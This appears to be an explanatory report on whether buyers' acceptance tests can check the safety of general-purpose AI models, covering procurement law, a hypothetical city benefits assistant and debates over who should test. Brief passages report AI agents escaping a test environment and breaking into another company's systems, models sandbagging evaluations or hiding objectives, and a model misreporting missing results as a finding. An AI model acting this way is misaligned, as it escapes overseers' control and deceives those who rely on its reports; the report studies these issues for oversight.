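# Can buyers' acceptance testing act as a safety check on general-purpose AI models?

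## Acceptance testing and how general-purpose AI models are bought

Acceptance testing is the testing a buyer does to decide whether to put a product into use. Organisations have long bought software this way, and they can do the same with general-purpose AI models, which have more uses than their developers can list in advance. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests in writing. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Whether buyers' tests are a meaningful check on the safety of frontier models depends partly on how purchasing works, because a test matters only if the buyer can still reject the model after seeing the results.

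The vendor is the company that sells the product. It may have developed the model inside the product or may license it from someone else. Buyers usually add instructions, documents, tools and settings to the model, and the result is a configured system.

### Acceptance testing in ordinary software purchasing

IEEE's *Acceptance Testing*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, places the test at the boundary between the developer and the customer, where its result has contractual weight. CWDS's *Validation / Acceptance Test*, a California state glossary entry, says the test establishes whether the system meets agreed criteria so that the user can decide whether to accept it. In practice, this requires agreed requirements, test cases, a pass mark, a decision on acceptance, and some remedy for defects found later.

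The UK government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), part of a model contract for public bodies that buy services, includes all of these as contract terms. The supplier first writes a general test strategy, then a plan for each test, then a specification with scripts, data and expected results. The buyer approves the plans. The supplier normally runs the tests, and the buyer may send witnesses, who can log faults but not help run the tests. Any departure from the agreed requirements is a "test issue", which the two sides grade from severity 1 (a crash or data loss with no recovery) down to 5.

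One issue of severity 1 or 2 is enough to fail a milestone. The test plan sets a maximum number of issues for the milder grades. If the count stays within that maximum, the buyer normally has to issue a certificate, which entitles the supplier to payment. If the count is higher but no severity 1 or 2 issues remain, the buyer may issue a conditional certificate tied to a repair plan. The buyer can recover the reasonable extra cost of re-testing from the supplier.

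Legal systems differ on what happens when a buyer finds a defect after acceptance. Under the UK schedule, a certificate transfers no risk to the buyer, who may still reject the product later. The UK government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) advises public bodies never to "accept" a service but to grant an "authority to proceed", so that the supplier keeps the risk that the service doesn't meet the specification.

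The US federal rule favours the seller more. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 46* (2026) defines acceptance as the act by which the government takes ownership of supplies or approves services rendered. When agencies order supplies from the price lists of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, the regulation makes acceptance conclusive unless the contract provides otherwise. The exceptions are latent defects, fraud, and mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects*, drawing on past cases, defines a latent defect as one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would have missed. *Absent Timely Revocation, Government Acceptance Is Conclusive* (2020), a case note by the law firm Bradley, describes how the government lost its claim over defective thermal sights for armoured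 vehicles after accepting them, declining a warranty, and failing to revoke its acceptance in time.

Vendor demonstrations are one of several other activities that resemble an acceptance test. The seller shows the product at work, usually on examples it chose and with no pass mark. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. In one city, evaluators scored written proposals, then invited the top three vendors to give live demonstrations. Such sessions gave sales staff considerable influence over how cities understood a product's benefits and dangers, and vendors often left out basic facts unless asked.

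A pilot is limited real use before the decision to deploy fully. It brings in questions that no test author thought of, but exposes real people to wrong answers. The UK government guidance treats pilots and contractual tests separately, since a buyer may want to stop after a pilot even if the supplier met every milestone. The buyer has to amend the standard contract to secure that right. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. If the vendor makes that statement about itself, it is an attestation. Neither normally involves the buyer's own documents and settings. Monitoring after launch does, but it catches a failure only after a user has encountered it.

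### Why a general-purpose model fits the scheme badly

A buyer can specify the correct output for every input to a payroll program, but nobody can do this for everything a general-purpose model might receive. Officials at NIST, the US standards agency, told federal auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist, because AI services are too varied and complex. In *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) also say that a model's many functions make it harder to test, and that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, have limited scope.

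A buyer can still write requirements for its own use of a model. But the test covers only those requirements, so a harmful answer to a question the buyer did not foresee may not breach any of them. The cities studied by Johnson and colleagues often left out a great deal. Their usual software reviews covered matters such as security, ease of use and compatibility, on the assumption that a program does what its makers programmed it to do. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false information.

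A further difficulty is that a language model typically chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The UK schedule calls for expected results, but one answer that matches the expected result proves little. The pass mark has to be a rate over many questions and repeated runs, and the test has to be large enough to measure that rate reliably.

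The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes AI bought as a product, such as a piece of software, from AI bought as a service, where the vendor supplies capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI acquisitions at four federal departments and agencies, with 44 contracts and agreements between them. Most were for services. Under the federal definition of acceptance, an agency that rents a model never takes ownership of it, and it approves only services already rendered, so its approval does not cover the model's later outputs.

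The vendor can also replace the model. GSA officials told GAO that they run a battery of tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. In their example scenarios, Lanus and colleagues use a different schedule: continuous testing for a model developed in-house, periodic testing for a bought model that the buyer has trained further, and a one-time acceptance test for a model bought off the shelf. That order matches how much access the buyer has to the model's inner workings, but it also means the buyer tests least often where it has the least control over changes. The usual legal remedy, which covers latent defects, does not help much here, because a fault that arrives with a new version did not exist at acceptance. The buyer would need a contract term that covers performance throughout the rental.

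### The routes by which organisations get a model

A direct contract leaves the most room for testing because the buyer writes the requirements and can ask for tests before the award, between signature and launch, or at both points. Officials of Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, told GAO that they had awarded relatively small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger purchases. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied were in a weaker position because they had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. Three employees regretted the terms of a contract after harms appeared in use.

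In a cloud marketplace, a cloud company hosts models from several developers, and customers connect their own software to the one they choose. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) took this route for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, and that the team chose its model after trying a range of them, including open-source ones. A buyer on this route can test whenever it likes and can put the same questions to rival models. It also builds the final system itself, so its key decision is whether to release that system, not whether to accept one from a vendor.

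Many organisations get a model without asking for one, as a feature inside other software. According to GAO, GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that met none of GSA's stated requirements. A buyer can test such a feature before using it only if it notices the feature and can keep it switched off until the test is done. Employees in several cities that Johnson and colleagues visited had struggled to disable AI features in software they depended on, and one city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable.

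Under a government-wide agreement, a central body negotiates once and other agencies place orders. GSA reported such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. The central body can test the model and each agency can test it for its own use, but the agency is bound by terms it did not write. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had this problem when it wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster damage. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and officials told GAO that they could not then require the vendor to carry out tests after the award. Cities do something similar when they "piggyback" on another government's contract.

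Free accounts and small subscriptions are the easiest AI tools to try out, but the least likely to be formally tested. Cities let employees spend small sums at their own discretion, so employees can start using a free or cheap tool without a tender or negotiated contract and, in some cities, without telling the technology department. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover such tools. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a full competitive purchase. Their evidence comes from interviews, mainly in larger cities, rather than a count of purchases, but it suggests that textbook acceptance tests are uncommon.

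### A city buys a benefits assistant

Suppose a city wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for help with rent, which papers to bring, and when to reapply. It contracts directly with a vendor that builds on another company's model.

The city first sets its requirements, and could borrow the criteria in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Under those criteria, answers must follow the official guidance that the system retrieves, address the question, and be accurate, complete and consistent. They must also avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that would damage the government's reputation. The acceptance test comes after the demonstrations and the contract signing. Benefits staff write questions they know the answers to, and the city grades possible errors by severity in advance. A missing link might be minor,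 while telling an eligible family that it does not qualify might be serious enough to fail the product on its own.

Such a test might have caught errors in the chatbot that New York City launched for business owners in October 2023. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), journalists found in 2024 that the chatbot suggested landlords could turn away tenants with federal rent vouchers, said shops could refuse cash, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. City staff could have looked up the correct answers to all of these questions before the launch. Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the mayor admitted some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The city took it down only in early February 2026, with a notice that its "beta test" had ended. The chatbot's foundations had reportedly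 cost nearly $600,000 to build.

If the benefits assistant passes, a pilot follows. The two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service put accuracy at 76 percent in its earliest benchmark and 90 percent in its latest, using a strict standard that could count an answer as inaccurate if it covered only part of a question. It published these rates without naming a minimum accuracy for launch. A city that wants its pilot to work as a test would have to set that minimum before the pilot begins.

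Release can also happen in stages. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes a soft launch on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and an official launch on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people used the assistant, and benefits were among the subjects in greatest demand. Monitoring continues for as long as the service runs, including when the model changes. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* notes that GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. The city's assistant could likewise pass its test on one model and later serve residents on another.

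### Three meanings of "safety check"

The city might call its acceptance test a safety check. That phrase can mean any of three things:

- **The product suits this use.** The assistant answers benefits questions well enough, and reliably enough, to be worth its price to the city.
- **It will not harm the people this use affects.** Residents do not lose money, housing or privacy because of what the assistant tells them or does with their data.
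- **The model is safe to exist and be sold at all.** Nobody, in any setting, can use it to do grave damage, such as building a weapon or breaking into critical computer systems, and it will not cause such damage by itself.

A product can suit its buyer and still harm other people. An assistant with 90 percent accuracy might save the city thousands of phone calls while making most of its errors on residents with complicated claims, and the average accuracy would not show this. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for how US federal agencies use and buy AI, singles out the uses where this danger is greatest. It calls a use of AI "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

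A city's tests would be even further removed from the safety of the model itself. During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into harmful or inappropriate replies, and the Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped every one. It describes two layers of safeguards around the model, one that blocks unsuitable questions before the model answers and another that checks the reply. The result is good evidence about that configured system but provides little evidence about the underlying model, which other customers can use without either layer.

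Specialist government bodies do examine models directly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. A city isn't responsible for that work and has little reason to take it on. If it rejects the benefits assistant, it protects its own residents from a bad product, but the developer can still sell the model to everyone else.

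## Three views on who should test

Writers on AI oversight disagree about who should test AI systems, and therefore about how much a buyer's own test is worth. Some say the organisation that deploys a system should test it, because the danger depends on how the system is used. Others want buyers to share the work through pooled government testing or independent laboratories. A third group says the most important checks have to happen before the developer sells the model. Few of these writers discuss acceptance tests by name, and the oldest argument dates from 2019, before large language models were widely used.

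### The deploying organisation should test

The first view is that the organisation deploying a system has to examine it for itself and can't leave the job to the vendor. Its holders argue that the harm a system does depends on what people use it for, and that the deployer knows that use better than anyone else. With a general-purpose model, the deployer also shapes the system's configuration and decides which answers a member of staff will check.

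Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) reach this conclusion through administrative law in *Procurement as Policy*. They write about government purchases of machine-learning systems, which work from patterns in data instead of explicit instructions. Somebody has to decide what such a system should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Officials used to make these kinds of judgements. When an agency buys the system as if it were ordinary machinery, the vendor makes them, with no public participation and no record of the reasons, and the agency gives up part of its responsibility for policy.

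Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss trial or commit another crime. Wisconsin used it in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this up to the state's supreme court, but the courts could not establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about it. They also cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm along with details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how to measure its success. Without such a record, an agency has no basis for setting a pass mark.

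Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to go beyond testing and treat these purchases as policymaking, by putting expert reasons on the record and giving the public a chance to object. A test would supply some of the evidence for those reasons.

*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, argues that states should use contracts to make their use of AI accountable, and calls procurement "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. Part of the reason is that regulation, the focus of most debate, is hard to pass, while agencies sign contracts every week, some of which run for a decade or more. Kim and Kesari analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were standard boilerplate. About 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3.0 percent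 with cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. The contracts rarely mention these matters, but the shares don't measure how often agencies test, since a single strong clause could secure the right to test everything. Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses, reviews that get stricter as the risk rises, and vendor fact sheets as a condition of award and renewal.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, go further and argue that US law already obliges federal agencies to evaluate what they deploy. They begin with a law school that nearly signed a licence for a generative AI platform. One clause barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, and the vendor dropped it only after last-minute negotiations. Accepting such a clause for a high-stakes use would have put a federal agency in conflict with OMB's purchasing requirements.

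The three authors find that those requirements rest on older laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programmes. Procurement law ties purchases to testing and quality standards and makes the contractor responsible for keeping evidence that its product conforms.

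They argue for evaluating deployed systems because other methods don't measure what happens when a system is put to use. A benchmark can show that a medical tool is good at picking out patients who would benefit from a treatment, but not whether patients get healthier once a hospital has the tool, because that also depends on whether doctors follow its advice and how it fits into their routines.

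Ho and colleagues give an example from benefits administration. Researchers at Stanford worked with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor on a randomised trial of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of a case. Staff liked the tool, and results looked better than the department's historical figures. But the trial did not find the time savings the researchers had expected. The tool would probably have passed an ordinary user acceptance test, in which staff try the product and say whether it works for them. A laboratory could not have run this trial without the department's own staff and cases.

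The same article acknowledges that the legal mandate has achieved little. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, yet its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. A new administration can also withdraw the AI-specific rules, because they rest on executive orders and OMB memos. Ho and colleagues name independence and resources as the two central problems, and those who hold the second view start from resources.

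### Buyers should share the testing

The case for sharing the testing is largely economic. Governments buy most of their AI, and many buy similar products. Few have the specialists to test a product properly, and one that does may be too small a customer to influence the vendor. If they pooled the work, they could afford better tests and would have more bargaining power.

*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites Senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts put the share higher for state and local governments, which are less likely to have the expertise to develop AI themselves. Even Kim and Kesari, who want each agency to use its contracts as a defence, write that many agencies are ill-equipped to evaluate performance.

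*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on experience with the first approach. For seven years, Royall led a team that evaluated new technology for the City of San Antonio. The team ran nearly 30 pilots, on products including AI-powered cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for purchasing staff, and found serious faults. Classification algorithms trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets, and the interfaces for connecting products to city systems were poorly documented and insecure.

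The team then added requirements based on its tests to the city's larger purchases, but found that it lacked the market leverage to make them work. San Antonio had much of what the first view requires, including a skilled team and years of local evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks who within a local government has both "the capacity and leverage" to manage the risks of the AI it buys. Royall's account suggests that a city can have the capacity and still lack the leverage.

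Royall wants cities to buy AI the way they buy other risky goods. For water-treatment chemicals, for example, federal agencies or standards bodies write the requirements, independent accredited laboratories do the testing, and the federal government oversees both, so cities don't have to devise their own tests. She says no such system exists for AI, where standards are mostly voluntary and audit methods vary. She proposes benchmarks for particular government uses, such as the accuracy of police reports that a model drafts, along with minimum standards for security and transparency.

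Governments would then write these benchmarks into cooperative contracts, the kind cities already "piggyback" on. Vendors would have a reason to meet the standard, because doing so would give them access to many cities at once. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, has begun the groundwork. Its procurement committee is pooling information from vendors, drafting shared contract templates, and looking for products that members could buy together. Royall calls these steps modest, and none of them is yet a testing laboratory. At the federal level, GSA's battery of tests on leading models is closer to one.

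Suppose fifty cities buy the benefits assistant from the same vendor. Many of their residents' questions will concern the same federal programmes, so fifty teams would write nearly the same test questions and look up the same answers. One laboratory could do this work once and use the time saved to add questions and repeat runs more often, which would let it measure error rates too low for a single city to detect. Each city would still have to test its own rules and documents.

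Sharing also has a drawback. The Federation of American Scientists points out that cooperative purchasing can lock many jurisdictions into the same contract terms, so a weak clause affects all of them. Shared tests carry the same risk. If a laboratory's test leaves out families with irregular income, all fifty cities that rely on it will miss the fault, whereas fifty separate tests would probably not all have the same gap. Royall's Midwestern algorithms are an example, since a laboratory that took its test data from similar campuses might have passed them.

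### The checks that matter come before sale

Holders of the third view do not think that more skill or bargaining power would solve the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts audit the companies that develop frontier models. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with published standards. They would have deep access to confidential material, including the inside of the model, records of its training, and interviews with staff. The argument for putting the checks there runs roughly as follows:

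1. The developer controls the model's basic abilities and behaviour, so an improvement at this stage carries over to every product built on the model.
2. People who can only use the finished product see too little to judge its risks.
3. Much of the possible harm would fall on people who are neither the buyer nor the buyer's users.
4. The most important checks must therefore take place at the developer, starting before the model goes on sale.

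Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for the second premise. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them. It may withhold details of its safeguards because criminals could use them to get around the safeguards. As systems grow more complex, the final answer reveals less about how the model arrived at it. More capable models may also perform badly on purpose when tested.

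A recent incident illustrates the third premise. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began in OpenAI's own testing, where no customer's acceptance test would apply. Outside scrutiny was limited even afterwards. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

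Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see. In one task, the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the model's internals. In another, the auditors tried to catch a developer that reported a model's answer to one input as its answer to a different one, and access to the internals was decisive. In a third, they tried to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one of the model's internal layers helped most, while more queries or a larger auditor helped modestly.

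These results support the third view for deception and manipulation, but much less for unfair treatment, which a buyer could look for from outside if it could send enough queries. The first two tasks used models far smaller and simpler than anything on sale. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise that was closer to real systems. One team had a model's internal values and training data while another could only send it questions, and only the first team discovered an objective hidden in the model.

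Agreeing that the checks should come early doesn't settle who should carry them out. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial accounting. They don't want to rely on developers alone, because a company racing to release a model has reasons to narrow its own safety review. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that relied heavily on self-certification. They don't want to rely mainly on governments either, since most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Using private auditors also avoids putting all oversight of AI in one institution's hands.

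Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares three proposals from heads of the largest developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

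Members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing. Under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Department of Energy would test the most powerful models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bipartisan group in the House introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

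According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The bill's definition of catastrophe is far removed from the concerns of an ordinary purchase. It covers certain single incidents, such as an attack with a weapon the model helped to create, that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

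Some developers have started giving outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of Brundage and colleagues. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather have outside evaluators study that material and publish their conclusions.

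Evaluators inside a company depend on its permission to be there, and the company chooses who they are. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The month before, Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. Government testers face pressure from within government. Staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

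Even a fully independent auditor might not know what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports a role for third parties but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a behavioural test only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the developer, but they say the top two are not yet feasible.

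### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "safety". People who hold the first view mainly ask whether a system suits its use and whether it harms the people it affects, while those who hold the third mostly ask whether the model is safe to sell at all. One person can consistently hold both views, and Daniel Ho co-wrote both *The Law of Evaluation* and the experiments on auditors' access.

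Brundage and colleagues say their audits need to be combined with other checks. Their audits leave out companies that only deploy other firms' models, and they expect separate assessments of how a system behaves in a particular high-risk setting. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, which would use the buyer's contract to advance the third view. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk obligations on developers but would preserve states' rules on what they buy and how they use it.

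The first two views overlap as well. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend shared centres of expertise, modelled on two federal technology teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, so that agencies don't each have to find their own specialists. Royall wants benchmarks for specific government uses, which agency staff know best.

For the benefits assistant, this suggests dividing the testing among three groups. Auditors would examine the developer's security and the model's dangerous abilities. A shared laboratory would test how well the assistant explains federal programmes. The city would test the assistant on local rules and documents, then monitor the effects on residents in a pilot.

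### Where they part

A city with a small budget can't pay for every layer, and may have to trust one to do another's work. The views then conflict on eight points:

1. **What a buyer's test can detect.** Supporters of the first view expect real documents and real questions to expose faults that benchmarks miss. On the third view, some of the worst behaviour is invisible from outside, however careful the buyer is.
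2. **How well buyers' tests have worked elsewhere.** If local testing is as valuable as the first view implies, it should have caught dangerous faults in earlier kinds of software. Hospitals' tests of their electronic health record systems are a chance to check.
3. **Whether a certificate can replace the buyer's test.** Royall's plan relies on cities accepting a laboratory's result, and Brundage and colleagues expect buyers to rely on shared audits instead of evaluating frontier models alone. But neither a laboratory nor an auditor normally sees the system as one buyer has configured it.
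4. **Whether buyers have the information and staff to test.** The second view assumes that most don't and that sharing is the cheapest remedy. Supporters of the first view can answer that agencies would hire evaluators if someone enforced their existing duties.
5. **What the law lets buyers test.** Ho and colleagues read federal law as a mandate to evaluate. That helps an agency little if it has signed a contract that leaves out the right to test, and federal law of this kind does not bind a private firm.
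6. **Whether a passed test still holds after the model changes.** All three views call for checks to continue after launch, but they imply different people to do them. A deployer sees what its users see, a shared laboratory could re-test once for everyone, and an auditor inside the developer might learn of a change before it goes live.
7. **Whether a buyer can refuse a model or force a change.** The first view depends on a buyer's willingness to walk away. San Antonio's experience suggests that vendors can ignore one city, which is why Royall wants cities to buy together and why some holders of the third view want a regulator that can block a release.
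8. **Which harms buyers leave out.** A public agency answers to the people its decisions affect, so it has some reason to test for harm to them. It has much less reason to test whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon, and the third view gives that risk the most weight.

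## What a buyer's test can detect

A buyer's test can find faults that occur often or that the buyer's staff think to look for. It gives much weaker evidence that a serious failure is rare, because a lower acceptable failure rate requires more trials. What a city learns about its benefits assistant therefore depends on how it chooses the questions, how many it asks, and how accurately it marks the answers.

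### Designing the test

The city's severity grades should cover more than wrong advice. Disclosing one resident's details to another, for example, belongs in the worst class. Each class needs its own limit, because in a single average, thousands of correct answers about opening times could offset a few lost rent payments. Lanus and colleagues list aggregate scores among the weaknesses of current testing, because such scores give little information about how a model behaves. The classes also depend on how the model is used. In one scenario from Lanus and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model turns text messages into drone commands, so a misreading that would only spoil a summary could send a drone to the wrong place.

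The test cases should come from the buyer's own work. A benefits office, for example, has years of phone calls and letters, and its staff can remove the names and agree on the correct answers in advance. The vendor should not have seen these cases. A developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model may do well on those questions without being better at the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching to the exam. They add that benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty to measure progress over earlier models instead of performance against people.

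The city needs a random sample of ordinary enquiries to estimate how often residents would get a wrong answer. It also needs questions that its staff expect the assistant to find difficult. New York's chatbot got the law on rent vouchers wrong. One question from a housing lawyer could have exposed the error, but a random sample of business owners' questions might have missed it. Hospitals similarly test their record systems by entering dangerous drug orders for invented patients. The city should report results for the two sets separately, because the share of hard questions that the assistant gets wrong does not show how often it fails in daily use.

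The city should also fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a demanding pass mark for freelance projects such as architectural drawings and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The best AI agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the nonprofit released the test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent.

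The grader, whether a person or a program, also makes mistakes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared two ways of grading code written by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for real software projects. The model's attempts passed the maintainers' automated tests 38 percent of the time. METR's reviewers then read a subset by hand and found none that could have been merged without changes. The tests mainly checked whether the core function worked, while the reviewers rejected any submission with a fault that would prevent merging.

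The city can measure its grader's error rate by mixing in answers that its experts know to be wrong and counting how many the grader catches. If the grader catches 80 out of 100, its true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. This check matters most when a language model does the grading, which is often the only affordable way to mark thousands of answers.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

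Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run something close to an acceptance test using its own work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly the context a new hire would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

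The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues treat that as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It capped their output length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test with short, checkable answers would probably have missed this kind of mistake.

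Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its public index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, however, Hong (2026) reports that Astra averaged 65 percent on tasks from Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a buyer who lets a model grade itself may get inflated scores.

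An organisation choosing between the two leaders by the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either. The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks, though, because in a set of 11 tasks like October's, one task can move the average by up to nine points. A different set of tasks can also change the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks but judged it poor at software engineering. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government. A benefits office would learn more from testing the models on a few hundred of its own cases than from either ranking.

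Epoch could learn this from a handful of tasks because the failures were common. Many faults that would matter to the city are also common enough to find with a small test. If the assistant gets 2 percent of ordinary questions wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If it gets 10 percent wrong, the error rate measured on a random sample of 500 will usually be within about 2.6 percentage points of the true rate.

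### Testing the configured system

Epoch tested each model in a workspace like those its staff use. A buyer has another reason to test its own set-up, because the same model can behave quite differently depending on how it is organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent (a model that carries out a task using tools) with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coders.

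In one experiment, the agents wrote programs to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers chose these targets so that no program could meet both. They ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times and counted how many of the sepsis cases among 100 test patients each program caught.

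With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second experiment, on a program that recommends news articles, involved a trade-off between the number of views and the share of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer could not have predicted how a team of copies of a model would behave by knowing only how the model behaved alone, and a good team result on the news task would have been misleading about the sepsis task.

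The researchers then read the agents' records, with a language model's help, to find out why. Coders in a team tended to stay within their assigned part of the program. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the sepsis gap. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

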